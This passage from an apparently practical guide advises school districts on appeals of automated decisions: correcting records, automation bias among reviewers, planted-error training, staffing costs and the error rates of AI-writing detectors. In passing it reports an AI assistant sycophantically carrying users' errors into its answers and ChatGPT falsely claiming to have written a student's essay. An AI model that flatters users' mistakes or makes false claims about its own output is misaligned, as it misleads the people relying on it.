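6. Correct every record that used the result. Mr. Okafor has to change the class list, the Math Support roster and the placement in the student-record system. If the dropout predictor also reads that placement, he has to correct it there. He should look again a week later, because an overnight data transfer can put the old result back. The original score belongs only in the appeal file, which a school covered by Colorado's law may need for at least three years to show that it complied.

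7. Report the error to the vendor. The report should give the program's version, the inputs, the output and the corrected result, without the child's name. The district also needs to find out whether its own software or the vendor's mixed up the two students' absences, and whether the same thing happened to anyone else. Negative numbers may have cost other children a place in Math 7 too, so someone should read the tests of students who scored just below 50.

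The last two steps take about five minutes for a single student, which brings the total to 40 minutes, or $30. Looking for other affected students takes longer.

### Does seeing the score first change the review?

The largest recent experiment on teachers took place in Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's answers with an incorrect suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had suggested the mark, then asked for the teacher's own.

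When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the correct mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

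Families mostly appeal scores that they think are too low, so this bias affects the cases a reviewer is likely to get. That is a good reason to hide who or what produced the score, as well as the score itself. A district also should not pick reviewers because they are good with technology. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

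A bigger problem than the AI label was that teachers marked inaccurately even when they thought the suggested mark came from a colleague. The suggestion was three points off, and these teachers finished nearly half that distance from the correct mark, despite having a checklist that showed which of the five answers were right. This looks like *anchoring*, the pull of a number on later judgments. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from ordinary disagreement about how to grade. Real essays come without such a checklist, which could make teachers rely more on the program or read more carefully.

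Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Participants, including physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Explanations increased this deference among the public, and when the AI was wrong, its fluent reasoning reduced their accuracy by about 21 percent. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than medical students did. For a school, this suggests choosing a reviewer who has taught the subject for some years and hiding the program's written feedback from them along with the score.

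An experiment in education found no such benefit. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, asked 59 trainee teachers to predict students' final grades from eight facts, including absences and earlier grades. About half saw the AI's prediction first, while the others made their own prediction and could then revise it. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who predicted first were less confident.

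This result should lower expectations of judging first a little, but the study was small and measured average error across all 25 predictions each person made. If the AI is usually about right, looking at its output early does little harm on average. An appeal is different because someone already has a reason to doubt the output, and the reviewer's job is to catch the occasional serious mistake. Lower confidence also isn't obviously bad in a reviewer. I still expect judging first to help somewhat, and it adds almost no time because the reviewer has to read the work anyway.

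The design of the review form can also affect whether teachers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a teacher can confirm a score with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, the form encourages agreement. The school should ask for the same written reasons whether the teacher confirms the score or changes it.

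A warning on the form may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people. Of those warned that the AI could be wrong, 93 percent later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 percent of those not warned. But noticing an error is easier than overruling it, so a warning does not replace writing down a first mark.

A district can also use those first marks to check how much the program's scores sway its reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measured this effect, called anchoring, by dividing the distance a person moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. Suppose a reviewer gives an essay a 5, sees the program's 3 and settles on a 4. She moved one point and remained one point away, so her result is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. A reviewer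 who never moves gets 0, and one who always adopts the program's score gets 1.

A high figure does not prove bias, because the program may have been right. The pathology researchers counted automation bias only when a person's first estimate was right, the AI was wrong and the person's final answer was wrong. A district could look for such cases by having two other teachers mark a sample of the reviewed essays.

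### How much human markers disagree

A changed score does not prove the program was wrong, because teachers often give the same work different marks. The best figures on this come from universities.

In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025), two people marked the same 30 answers to a coding question worth 15 marks at a Turkish university. One marker averaged 6.8 and the other 9.0. When they marked the answers again within about a week, they averaged 7.1 and 8.8, so each was fairly consistent but they still disagreed. A student who appealed could gain or lose about two marks depending on who reviewed the answer.

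*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with teaching assistants on 3,945 calculus answers at the University of California, Irvine. Their scores differed by at most one point on 68 to 86 percent of answers, depending on the quiz, but some questions were worth only three or four points, so a one-point difference could be substantial. A separate group of reviewers came within one point of the AI on more than 90 percent of answers. These reviewers were checking the AI's work using its own scoring guide, so anchoring may explain some of the extra agreement.

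Averages can also hide which students lose out. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a test of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays in which ChatGPT tended to give weak essays higher marks than human markers did, and strong essays lower marks. For one essay, the AI and human marks differed by 40 points out of 100. According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a district cannot simply rely on another institution's figures.

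#### What a second marker adds

The essay in the opt-out example deserves a 4, but teachers mark it a point too high or too low half the time. If the program correctly gave it a 4, a review by one teacher would still change the score half the time.

The district could instead have two teachers mark the essay without seeing the program's score or each other's. If they agree, their score stands. If they disagree, a third teacher marks it and the middle score stands. This gives the correct score about 69 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Five out of eight appeals need the third teacher, so at five minutes a reading, the average cost per appeal rises from $3.75 to $9.84.

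Human review is probably worthwhile when a score decides whether a student can take a course, but not when the score only appears in a report.

Many districts will want to promise that an appeal cannot lower a score, because fear of a lower score would discourage families from appealing. But the promise also lets students gain from a scoring error without risking a loss. With one new reading, a quarter of students who correctly received a 4 would come out of an appeal with a 5. With the two-or-three-reader method, about 16 percent would. When students compete for places, the district should decide in advance whether it can accept these errors.

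To find out how much of the change is ordinary disagreement, the district can mix the 100 appealed essays with 100 others that the program gave the same scores, without telling teachers which are which. Suppose one new reading changes the scores of 70 appealed essays and 50 of the others. The 20 extra changes among the appealed essays suggest that families are spotting real mistakes. The 50 changes among the others could reflect disagreement between markers, mistakes that nobody appealed, or both. The additional readings cost $375 and also make the review more blind, because teachers no longer know whether a family has complained. If further readings confirm a mistake in an essay nobody appealed, the district should correct that score too.

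### Using AI in the review

A district with hundreds of appeals may want to let AI handle them. Aytutuldu and colleagues tried this in the same programming course. An AI tool marked the exams, and students could object through an online form. A language model then answered each objection using the question, the scoring guide, the student's answer and the first evaluation. Students filed 185 appeals from about 850 papers, and 137 of them, or 74 percent, led to a different mark. The average mark on the appealed work rose from about 22 to 34 out of 100.

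Aytutuldu and colleagues did not report having people re-mark the appealed work, so their results don't establish that the first marks were wrong three-quarters of the time. Some of the changes may have been corrections, and the model may have made others only because someone objected. A district could test for this by submitting objections to answers that two teachers agree the program marked correctly, then counting how many marks go up. It could also submit each objection twice, once in polished prose and once in a few blunt words. If the polished version succeeds more often, the appeal system favors families who write well.

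Of the 49 students who answered a survey at the end of the semester, 22 found the tool's feedback helpful, but 43 did not want the course to use it again and none expressed confidence in its fairness. The survey covered the whole tool, so it does not show how much of the distrust came from the appeals.

In the Saudi exam study, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the instructor checked every AI report before recording a mark. Students then had at least five working days to look at the report and their paper. They had an unconditional right to regrading, in which the instructor would mark the original paper and replace the AI's mark with the new one.

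The system also flagged 46 of the 60 papers for the instructor's attention, mostly because it flagged any total within two marks of a grade boundary. The boundaries were 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, so every total from 8 to 19 qualified. Flagging so many papers doesn't help a busy reviewer decide where to look. Yu and colleagues used a narrower signal for some difficult answers. They ran the AI three times and sent the answer to a person if exactly one run gave full credit. They acknowledge that they have no systematic rule for when a person should step in.

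Reviewers may do better to start with the students who stand to lose most. The Saudi study cites an earlier trial on 252 thermodynamics exams in Zürich, in which about 95 percent of the students the AI passed deserved to pass. But the AI passed only about half of the students who deserved it. A school that sees the same pattern should have a person read the papers the AI didn't pass first.

The Saudi study's most useful evidence for appeals comes from 20 papers that the instructor marked before seeing the AI's marks. The instructor's and the AI's marks differed by at least half a mark in 116 of 440 cases. After looking again, the instructor changed 11 of their own marks and seven of the AI's, and left the other 98 differences alone. In several of its mistakes, the AI gave credit for the right keywords when the student had shown no understanding of them.

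Eight of the 11 changes to the human marks raised them to match the AI's. The instructor knew by then which marks were the AI's, so anchoring may explain some of these changes. Still, the comparison probably caught real mistakes in both sets of marks.

After those corrections, the AI's totals differed from the instructor's by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20. The study measured how closely the two agreed, how consistent the AI was and whether its feedback was accurate. It was not designed to test whether the right to regrading worked, for instance whether the students with wrong marks were the ones who used it. The same instructor set the exam, checked the AI's marks and would have handled any regrading request, so students had no independent reviewer.

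A school can still use AI to help with the review. Once Ms. Hale has written down her decision, she could ask an approved AI tool to list anything in the test that counts against that decision, then check each point herself. The tool should use a different model from the one that produced the original score, because that model might repeat its mistakes. AI can also help Mr. Okafor search for other students with mixed-up absences or draft a translation of the letter for an interpreter to check.

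## Training and staffing for appeals

The Math 7 appeal went well partly because the mother called Mr. Okafor, who knew what to do. If she had called the front office, the appeal would have depended on whether the person who answered also knew.

The share of US teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent in fall 2025 and 42 percent in winter 2026, according to surveys reported in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). Only 9 percent had ongoing training. In November, *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026) reported that most educators had now had some AI training. Most teacher education programs also offer at least some instruction on AI, according to *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026).

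Teachers are much less often taught how to handle AI mistakes than how to use AI tools. In a summer 2025 survey of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12, reported in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, 29 percent had learned how to use AI tools effectively, 17 percent had learned how to check them, for instance by reviewing AI-assigned grades, and 14 percent had learned what to do when a tool seems to be wrong. Yet 23 percent said that an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated students unfairly or damaged the community's trust.

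Schools have not filled the gap with written rules. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that 58 percent of the 2,069 public-school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. A district that bases its training on what teachers ask for may not fill the gap either, because the three topics teachers in the 2025 survey most wanted were using AI tools, detecting AI-written work and responding to students who misuse AI.

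### A syllabus for each role

Four groups need training, and most of them need only an hour or two.

| Role | Time | Content | Exercise | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 1 hour | How families describe an automated decision, who handles appeals, when the appeal period starts | Sort 20 messages, 8 of them appeals | Forward all 8 appeals and no more than 3 of the other messages |
| Teachers | 2 hours | What an output measures, which data it uses, where it tends to go wrong | Explain a score to a colleague playing a parent | The "parent" can repeat what the program used, one way it could be wrong and how to appeal |
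| Reviewers | 6 hours | The review procedure, the system's known limits, automation bias | Judge 40 past cases, 10 of them with a planted error | Catch at least 8 errors and reject no more than 3 correct outputs |
| Leaders | 2 hours | Who can suspend a system, what happens to the decisions it has already influenced | Respond to two mock batches of appeals, one with a shared fault | Suspend the system for the shared fault and keep it running for the other batch |

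Each course can start with a short talk and move quickly to practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in this format for second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot.

None of the eight appeals in the office exercise should contain the word "appeal" or "algorithm," because a parent is more likely to write, "My son is in the wrong math class. Who do I talk to?" The pass standard is deliberately stricter about missed appeals than about messages forwarded unnecessarily. Forwarding a message about a lost jacket wastes two minutes of Mr. Okafor's time, but missing an appeal can leave a child in the wrong class for a term.

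Teachers need to know the system well enough to answer a parent's obvious questions. *Case Studies in AI*, a set of training slides for school staff, lists useful ones, including how often the system makes mistakes, under what conditions, and whether anyone besides the vendor has tested it. In a practice meeting, the colleague playing the parent should also ask something the teacher cannot know, such as why one test question counted more than another. The teacher should pass for answering "I don't know, but I'll find out by Thursday" and fail for inventing an explanation.

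Leaders can train on mock batches of appeals. The first batch might contain 15 appeals, nine of them about essays whose second page the scoring program skipped. The principal should suspend the scoring, put the consequences on hold for every student whose essay ran to two pages, and ask someone to identify those students. The second batch might contain 15 unrelated complaints, of which reviewers have upheld two. Suspending the system in that case would disrupt hundreds of decisions for little reason. The district should name at least two people who can suspend a system without the vendor's agreement, since one of them may be away.

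### The planted-error exercise

The exercise tests whether reviewers can tell a wrong output from a right one. The district collects past math placements, removes the names, and has two experienced teachers decide each one separately from the student's work. It drops any case on which they disagree and continues until it has 40 cases. The output agrees with the teachers in 30 of them, and the district changes the output in the other ten to give the wrong class. It makes these changes on copies, never in the live student records.

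As in a real appeal, reviewers write down a decision before they open the system's output. They do not know how many outputs are wrong. At six minutes a case, the exercise takes four hours, which a district can split over two afternoons. A talk and a discussion of the results fill the other two hours of the course.

The errors planted in training cases should resemble those reviewers will meet, such as counting another student's absences or applying last year's cutoff. A few should come with a fluent explanation, because in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging tutoring decisions relied more on wrong AI suggestions when written reasoning accompanied them.

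Peh, Dodgson and colleagues faced similar problems when they designed a test of how well people work with AI, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). They asked a model to state a falsehood about the test materials, but it refused, and its explanations sometimes revealed the trick. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. They also recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. A school could use a correct Math 7 placement for a student with 25 absences.

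Reviewers should do the exercise without an AI tool, because the exercise has to measure their own ability to find errors. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a faulty draft along with its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs, so a reviewer with a chatbot could pass without reading anything. That result is a good reason to run an AI check after a real review.

#### Reading the results

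Suppose four people take the exercise.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | Correct outputs rejected (of 30) | Cases right (of 40) | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Hale | 8 | 3 | 35 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Lund | 3 | 0 | 33 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Ms. Price | 10 | 21 | 19 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Mr. Bell | 5 | 15 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The number of cases someone gets right is a poor guide to how well they catch errors. Mr. Lund got only two fewer right than Ms. Hale, yet he let seven of the ten errors through. Someone who accepted every output without reading the work would get 30 of the 40 right.

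Counting only the errors caught would be just as misleading, because Ms. Price would come first. She caught all ten, but only by rejecting most outputs, including 70 percent of the correct ones. Peh and colleagues warn that scoring a test this way rewards suspicion. Mr. Bell rejected half of the errors and half of the correct outputs, which is no better than chance.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which measures how well people can tell two things apart separately from their tendency to favor one answer. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer caught and F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejected. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, the usual correction adds a half to each count and one to each total. For Ms. Hale, H is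 8.5 ÷ 11, or 0.77, and F is 3.5 ÷ 31, or 0.11. Her d′ is 0.75 − (−1.21), or about 2.0.

A reviewer's leaning is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A positive value means the reviewer leans toward accepting outputs, and a negative value means the reviewer leans toward rejecting them. Mr. Lund's sensitivity is close to Ms. Hale's, so he seems able to tell good outputs from bad ones but reluctant to act on the difference. Mr. Bell probably needs to go back to the scoring guide.

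The decisions people wrote down before opening the program's output help explain their mistakes. If Mr. Lund first chose the right class in five of the seven cases he missed, he read the work well and then changed his answer to match the program's. He needs practice in keeping a decision when the output gives him no new reason to change it, rather than another lesson on negative numbers.

One round is too short to show whether someone is a good reviewer. In a round with ten errors, a person who catches 80 percent of errors in the long run would catch fewer than eight about one time in three, and a person who catches 60 percent would catch eight or more about one time in six. A district should let people retake the exercise with new cases and add up the results over several rounds.

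It should also be careful about applying the results to other work. In the formula Peh and colleagues use, the evidence a reviewer should require before rejecting an output rises in proportion to the odds that the output is right. Those odds are 3 to 1 in the exercise, where one output in four is wrong. If one in 20 ordinary placements is wrong, the odds are 19 to 1, so a reviewer checking a routine sample should require evidence more than six times as strong. Appeals probably contain more errors than that, since the Bar-Ilan course upheld most of its appeals, so the exercise's error rate is reasonable for practising them.

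### Does training reduce deference?

Researchers can more easily show that training changes what people know about AI than that it changes what they accept from it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about language models by acting as one being trained, and 133 others formed a control group. The trained group reported higher AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4, or about 0.58 standard deviations). But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the training and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The control group had also heard about AI's limits, and that alone may have lowered their trust. Neither the literacy measure nor the trust measure shows whether someone would notice a wrong score.

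In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how school students handled a language model's answers in a science task, but the test came only two days later. The study also took place in one school, and workshop attendance depended on class schedules, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

The most encouraging figures come from a comparison of groups, not a trial of training. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 percent. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training. They also did not seem any readier to accept correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. This is another reason for schools to count wrongly rejected outputs as well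 as wrongly accepted ones.

Two randomized trials in medicine studied physicians with AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared wrong advice with error-free advice, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a nudge on 72 physicians. Because all the physicians had already been trained, the trials cannot show how much the training helped.

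Experienced staff, such as department heads, should do the training exercise too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions lowered very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

In the experiment described earlier, warnings had a small effect on a weaker measure, raising the share of people who reported noticing errors by 11.4 percentage points. The evidence on accountability is vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. That is a reason to have reviewers sign their decisions, but a district can't use it to estimate how many more errors they will catch.

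Training may also do little about mistakes that begin with the reviewer. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI-literacy lesson and found that it did not significantly reduce how often an AI assistant carried users' errors into its answers. The assistant did copy wrong items into the same place in a ranking less often (odds ratio 0.26). If a trained reviewer asks an AI tool to check a decision, the tool could still repeat the reviewer's mistake.

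Little is known about how long any benefit of training lasts, and working alongside AI may not build the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged true and false information, with AI help for part of each session. Their unaided accuracy on new items declined from week to week.

A district can collect better evidence than this by testing its own staff. Suppose six reviewers catch 36 of 60 planted errors before the course and 48 afterward. The district should test them again with new cases a term later. If they catch only 40, it needs to repeat the training each term, shortly before the appeals arrive. If they still catch 48 but now reject twice as many correct outputs, the course has mainly made them more suspicious.

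### How many reviewers a district needs

Suppose a district makes 1,200 automated decisions a term and families appeal 5 percent of them. That gives 60 first reviews, and if one in five goes to a second review, the total is 72. At 45 minutes each (the 40 minutes Ms. Hale's review took, plus five to log it), the reviews would take 54 hours. Two reviewers sharing the work over ten school days would each spend 2.7 hours a day on it.

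| | 5% appeal | 15% appeal |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 60 | 180 |
| Second reviews | 12 | 36 |
| Total hours | 54 | 162 |
| Hours a day for each of two reviewers | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Hours a day for each of six reviewers | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Cost at $45 an hour | $2,430 | $7,290 |

The 54-hour total is based on one person doing each second review, so the two reviewers can swap files. With a panel of three, those 12 cases would take 27 hours instead of nine, raising the total to 72. Second reviews would come later because families need time to decide whether to go on, so each reviewer would work 2.25 hours a day on reviews during the first ten days.

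If appeals triple, two reviewers would each need to spend 8.1 hours a day on them, which is longer than the school day. If they kept to their usual 2.7 hours, the work would take 30 school days, and the last child in line would wait six weeks for an answer due in two. A district that normally needs two reviewers should train six. Training the four extra people for six hours each costs $1,080 in total, and they can also fill in when a reviewer is ill or has a conflict of interest.

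A sudden jump in appeals may have a single cause, so someone should read the first 20 together before the reviewers work through the rest. ClassCloud, an AI company with a newsletter for school districts, reports that an assistant superintendent in Lowell, Massachusetts, reviewed nearly 1,000 essays after a third-grade teacher noticed wrong scores on the 2025 state test. At five minutes each, that would take about 83 hours, or two full working weeks.

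The district should count the cost of appeals when it decides whether to buy the software. Having staff decide all 1,200 placements at 15 minutes each would cost $13,500. With $2,430 in appeals, the software would save $11,070 in staff time, before the price of the license. That saving would disappear if about 28 percent of families appealed, or at a lower rate with the license included.

### Protected time and pay

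A reviewer who spends 2.7 hours a day on appeals misses more than three 50-minute classes. If the school doesn't arrange a substitute, the reviews will happen in the evening, when a tired teacher may agree with the program just to finish sooner. The school knows placement dates months ahead, so it can book substitutes for the ten days that follow and cancel some if few families appeal.

Reviewers who work outside their contracted hours should get their normal hourly rate. Paying by the file is riskier because it rewards skimming. At $33.75 a file, a teacher who spends the full 45 minutes earns $45 an hour, while one who skims it in 15 earns $135. The pay must also be the same whether the reviewer confirms a decision or changes it. Principals should not use the number of overturned decisions in a teacher's evaluation, because a careful reviewer who draws difficult cases can have many decisions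 overturned in a month. The planted-error results are a fairer measure, since every reviewer gets the same cases.

### Conflicts of interest in small schools

The rule that kept Ms. Rivera and her staff out of the Math 7 review should also exclude anyone who is related to the student or chose the software. Teachers who would gain or lose the student have a less obvious conflict. If Math 7 already has 31 children, its teacher may favor placing the 32nd in Math Support to keep the class from growing.

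A school with one math teacher cannot satisfy these rules alone, but it also has few appeals. If 5 percent of 80 automated decisions a term are appealed and one appeal needs a second review, the school needs five reviews, which take less than four hours in total. Two small districts can exchange files and review each other's cases. Each file should include the course plan, because an outside reviewer may not know, for example, that the school teaches negative numbers in October. Small districts can also share one set of 40 exercise cases, which also makes reviewers less likely to recognize the students.

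FERPA does not necessarily prevent this. *Case Studies in AI* explains that a school can treat a consultant or volunteer as a school official if that person does work employees would otherwise do and the school directly controls how they use the records. A teacher from the next district or a retired colleague could qualify. The districts should put these conditions in a short written agreement and check that the school's annual FERPA notice covers outside reviewers.

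In a small town, the outside reviewer may still know the family from church or the hockey team. Removing the student's name helps less when other details identify them, such as being the only seventh-grader who missed a month for surgery. A reviewer who knows the family should disclose the connection in writing and let the family choose to accept that reviewer or wait a few days for someone else.

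## Appealing an accusation made by an AI detector

Ms. Hale could check the Math 7 placement against a test with right and wrong answers. A teacher whose software flags an essay as AI-written has no comparable test, because nobody saw the student write it. A plagiarism checker at least shows the source that matches the student's words. An AI detector gives only a label and a number, with no evidence to check, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

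### How a detector reaches a score

Hao (2026), a researcher at the testing organization ETS, describes how developers usually build a detector in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*. They collect essays by people and by language models, then train a program to tell them apart. Some programs use features a person can inspect, such as *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words, but so does some plain human prose. Other programs learn cues from the essays themselves. These programs are often slightly more accurate, but it is hard to explain why they flagged a particular essay.

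The program turns these patterns into a score and flags any essay above a cutoff. The score measures how closely the essay resembles AI writing, not the probability that the student used AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) looked for the cutoff that best separated human from AI text. For one commercial detector, Originality.ai, the best cutoff was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. A novel that scored 0.31 would therefore be classified as AI-written, while a résumé with the same score would be classified as human-written.

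A result of 76 percent can be the share of the text that the software flagged, rather than a measure of how much the whole essay resembles AI writing. Even a correct flag does not prove cheating if the assignment allowed the kind of help the student used.

Some teachers ask a chatbot instead of using a detector. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT answered yes, and the student had to explain to several teachers and school board members how AI works. Hao calls asking a chatbot highly unreliable. A school should give a chatbot's answer no weight.

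### What a flag means in 1,000 essays

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The chance that a flagged essay was written by AI then depends on how many students used AI.

| | 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written | 20 of 1,000 essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Other essays flagged | 18 | About 20 |
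| All flags | 98 | About 36 |
| Share of flags that are false | 18% | 55% |

The probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is *sp* ÷ [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of essays that are AI-written, *s* is the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of other essays that it flags. With these error rates, false flags outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about 2.4 percent of essays are AI-written. Because the probability depends on *p*, a teacher can't conclude from the detector's 98 percent accuracy on honest work that there's a 98 percent chance a flagged student cheated.

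### Measured error rates

In recent tests, the best commercial detectors wrongly flagged well under 2 percent of human-written texts. The tests used writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it was safe to assume that people had written it. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages by published authors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used applications to a US master's program. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of academic papers.

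| Test | Human writing | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | At least five essays per applicant | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |

Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cutoffs using the same passages they tested it on, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they would on new passages. Zero errors in 495 passages is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6 percent, or six false flags among 980 honest essays. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts. At that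 rate, there would be about one false flag in every five batches of 1,000 essays.

These are good results, but none of the tests used essays by 15-year-olds or included Turnitin, the detector many schools already have. According to its competitor Pangram, Turnitin reports falsely flagging 0.51 percent of academic documents. At that rate, a student who hands in 30 honest essays a year has a 14 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing may get several flags while most classmates get none.

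Schools should be especially wary of free detectors. Jabarian and Imas found that the open-source detector RoBERTa wrongly flagged 31 to 78 percent of human-written passages, depending on the genre. Schools should also ignore "mixed" labels, which classify a text as part human and part AI. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's mixed labels and its less confident results as flags, the false-flag rate per essay rose about tenfold.

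Detectors miss AI text more often than they wrongly flag human writing. In Epoch AI's test, they caught nearly everything a model wrote from a simple prompt but missed 10 to 18 percent of passages in which the model imitated a particular author. In the larger test, Pangram missed 27 to 45 percent of the AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field. A result that finds no AI text is therefore weak evidence that a student wrote the essay alone.

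### Second-language writers and edited text

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 study, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints. The detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. False flags fell when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays and rose when it simplified the eighth-graders' vocabulary, so those detectors were in effect penalizing plain words.

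Later tests do not support a general claim that detectors are biased against second-language writers. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-flag rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, though graduate applicants probably write better English than most teenagers who are still learning it. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 publicly available detectors on the same academic manuscripts, written by second-language writers before ChatGPT. The false-flag rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the detector.

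Park and colleagues also tested the manuscripts after professional editors had improved the English. The editing company supplied the manuscripts and employs one of the three researchers. One detector's rate of false flags rose from 25 to 32 percent, and another's fell from 17 to 8 percent. So a student who gets help from a tutor could become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the school uses.

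Detectors need to be tested separately on work in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that, of two widely downloaded detectors, one flagged 81 percent of human-written passages in Kazakh and the other flagged 26 percent. There is less evidence on disability. Chambers and Kelley found that a 2019 detector flagged 1.9 percent of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of other posts, but a school can infer little about current products from this result.

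For many second-language students, the bigger risk now comes from using AI to polish their own work. When Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the results and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. They then put the AI-rewritten and AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer," software that rewrites text to evade detection, and the detectors flagged no more than about 4 percent. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy an honest draft may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and then uses a humanizer.

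This comparison has limits. The model had to rewrite each abstract, so a grammar check might trigger fewer flags. Jabarian and Imas also found that Pangram held up well against a different humanizer. But Hao concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text that a person and an AI wrote together, and many disputes will be about that kind of text.

### Evidence about who wrote the essay

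The best evidence is about how this student wrote this essay. Every kind can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | An argument that changed over several days | A student can have AI produce them afterward |
| Version history | Whether the text grew gradually or arrived all at once | An honest student may paste from a phone, and a dishonest one may retype a chatbot's essay |
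| A conversation | Whether the student understands the argument and the choices behind it | A nervous student may freeze, and a well-prepared one may explain an essay AI wrote |
| Earlier work | Whether the vocabulary and habits are familiar | Students improve, get help and write worse against the clock |
| References | A book that doesn't exist is a strong sign of AI | The student may have copied a bad reference from a website |

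Version history is most useful when it shows revision. Hao explains that people composing text naturally pause, type in bursts, backtrack and revise, and that these patterns largely disappear or look very different when someone copies out a finished text. The evidence comes mostly from controlled computer-based tests that record keystrokes. A teacher looking at an ordinary document can still check for deleted sentences and moved paragraphs, which are more informative than the total time spent.

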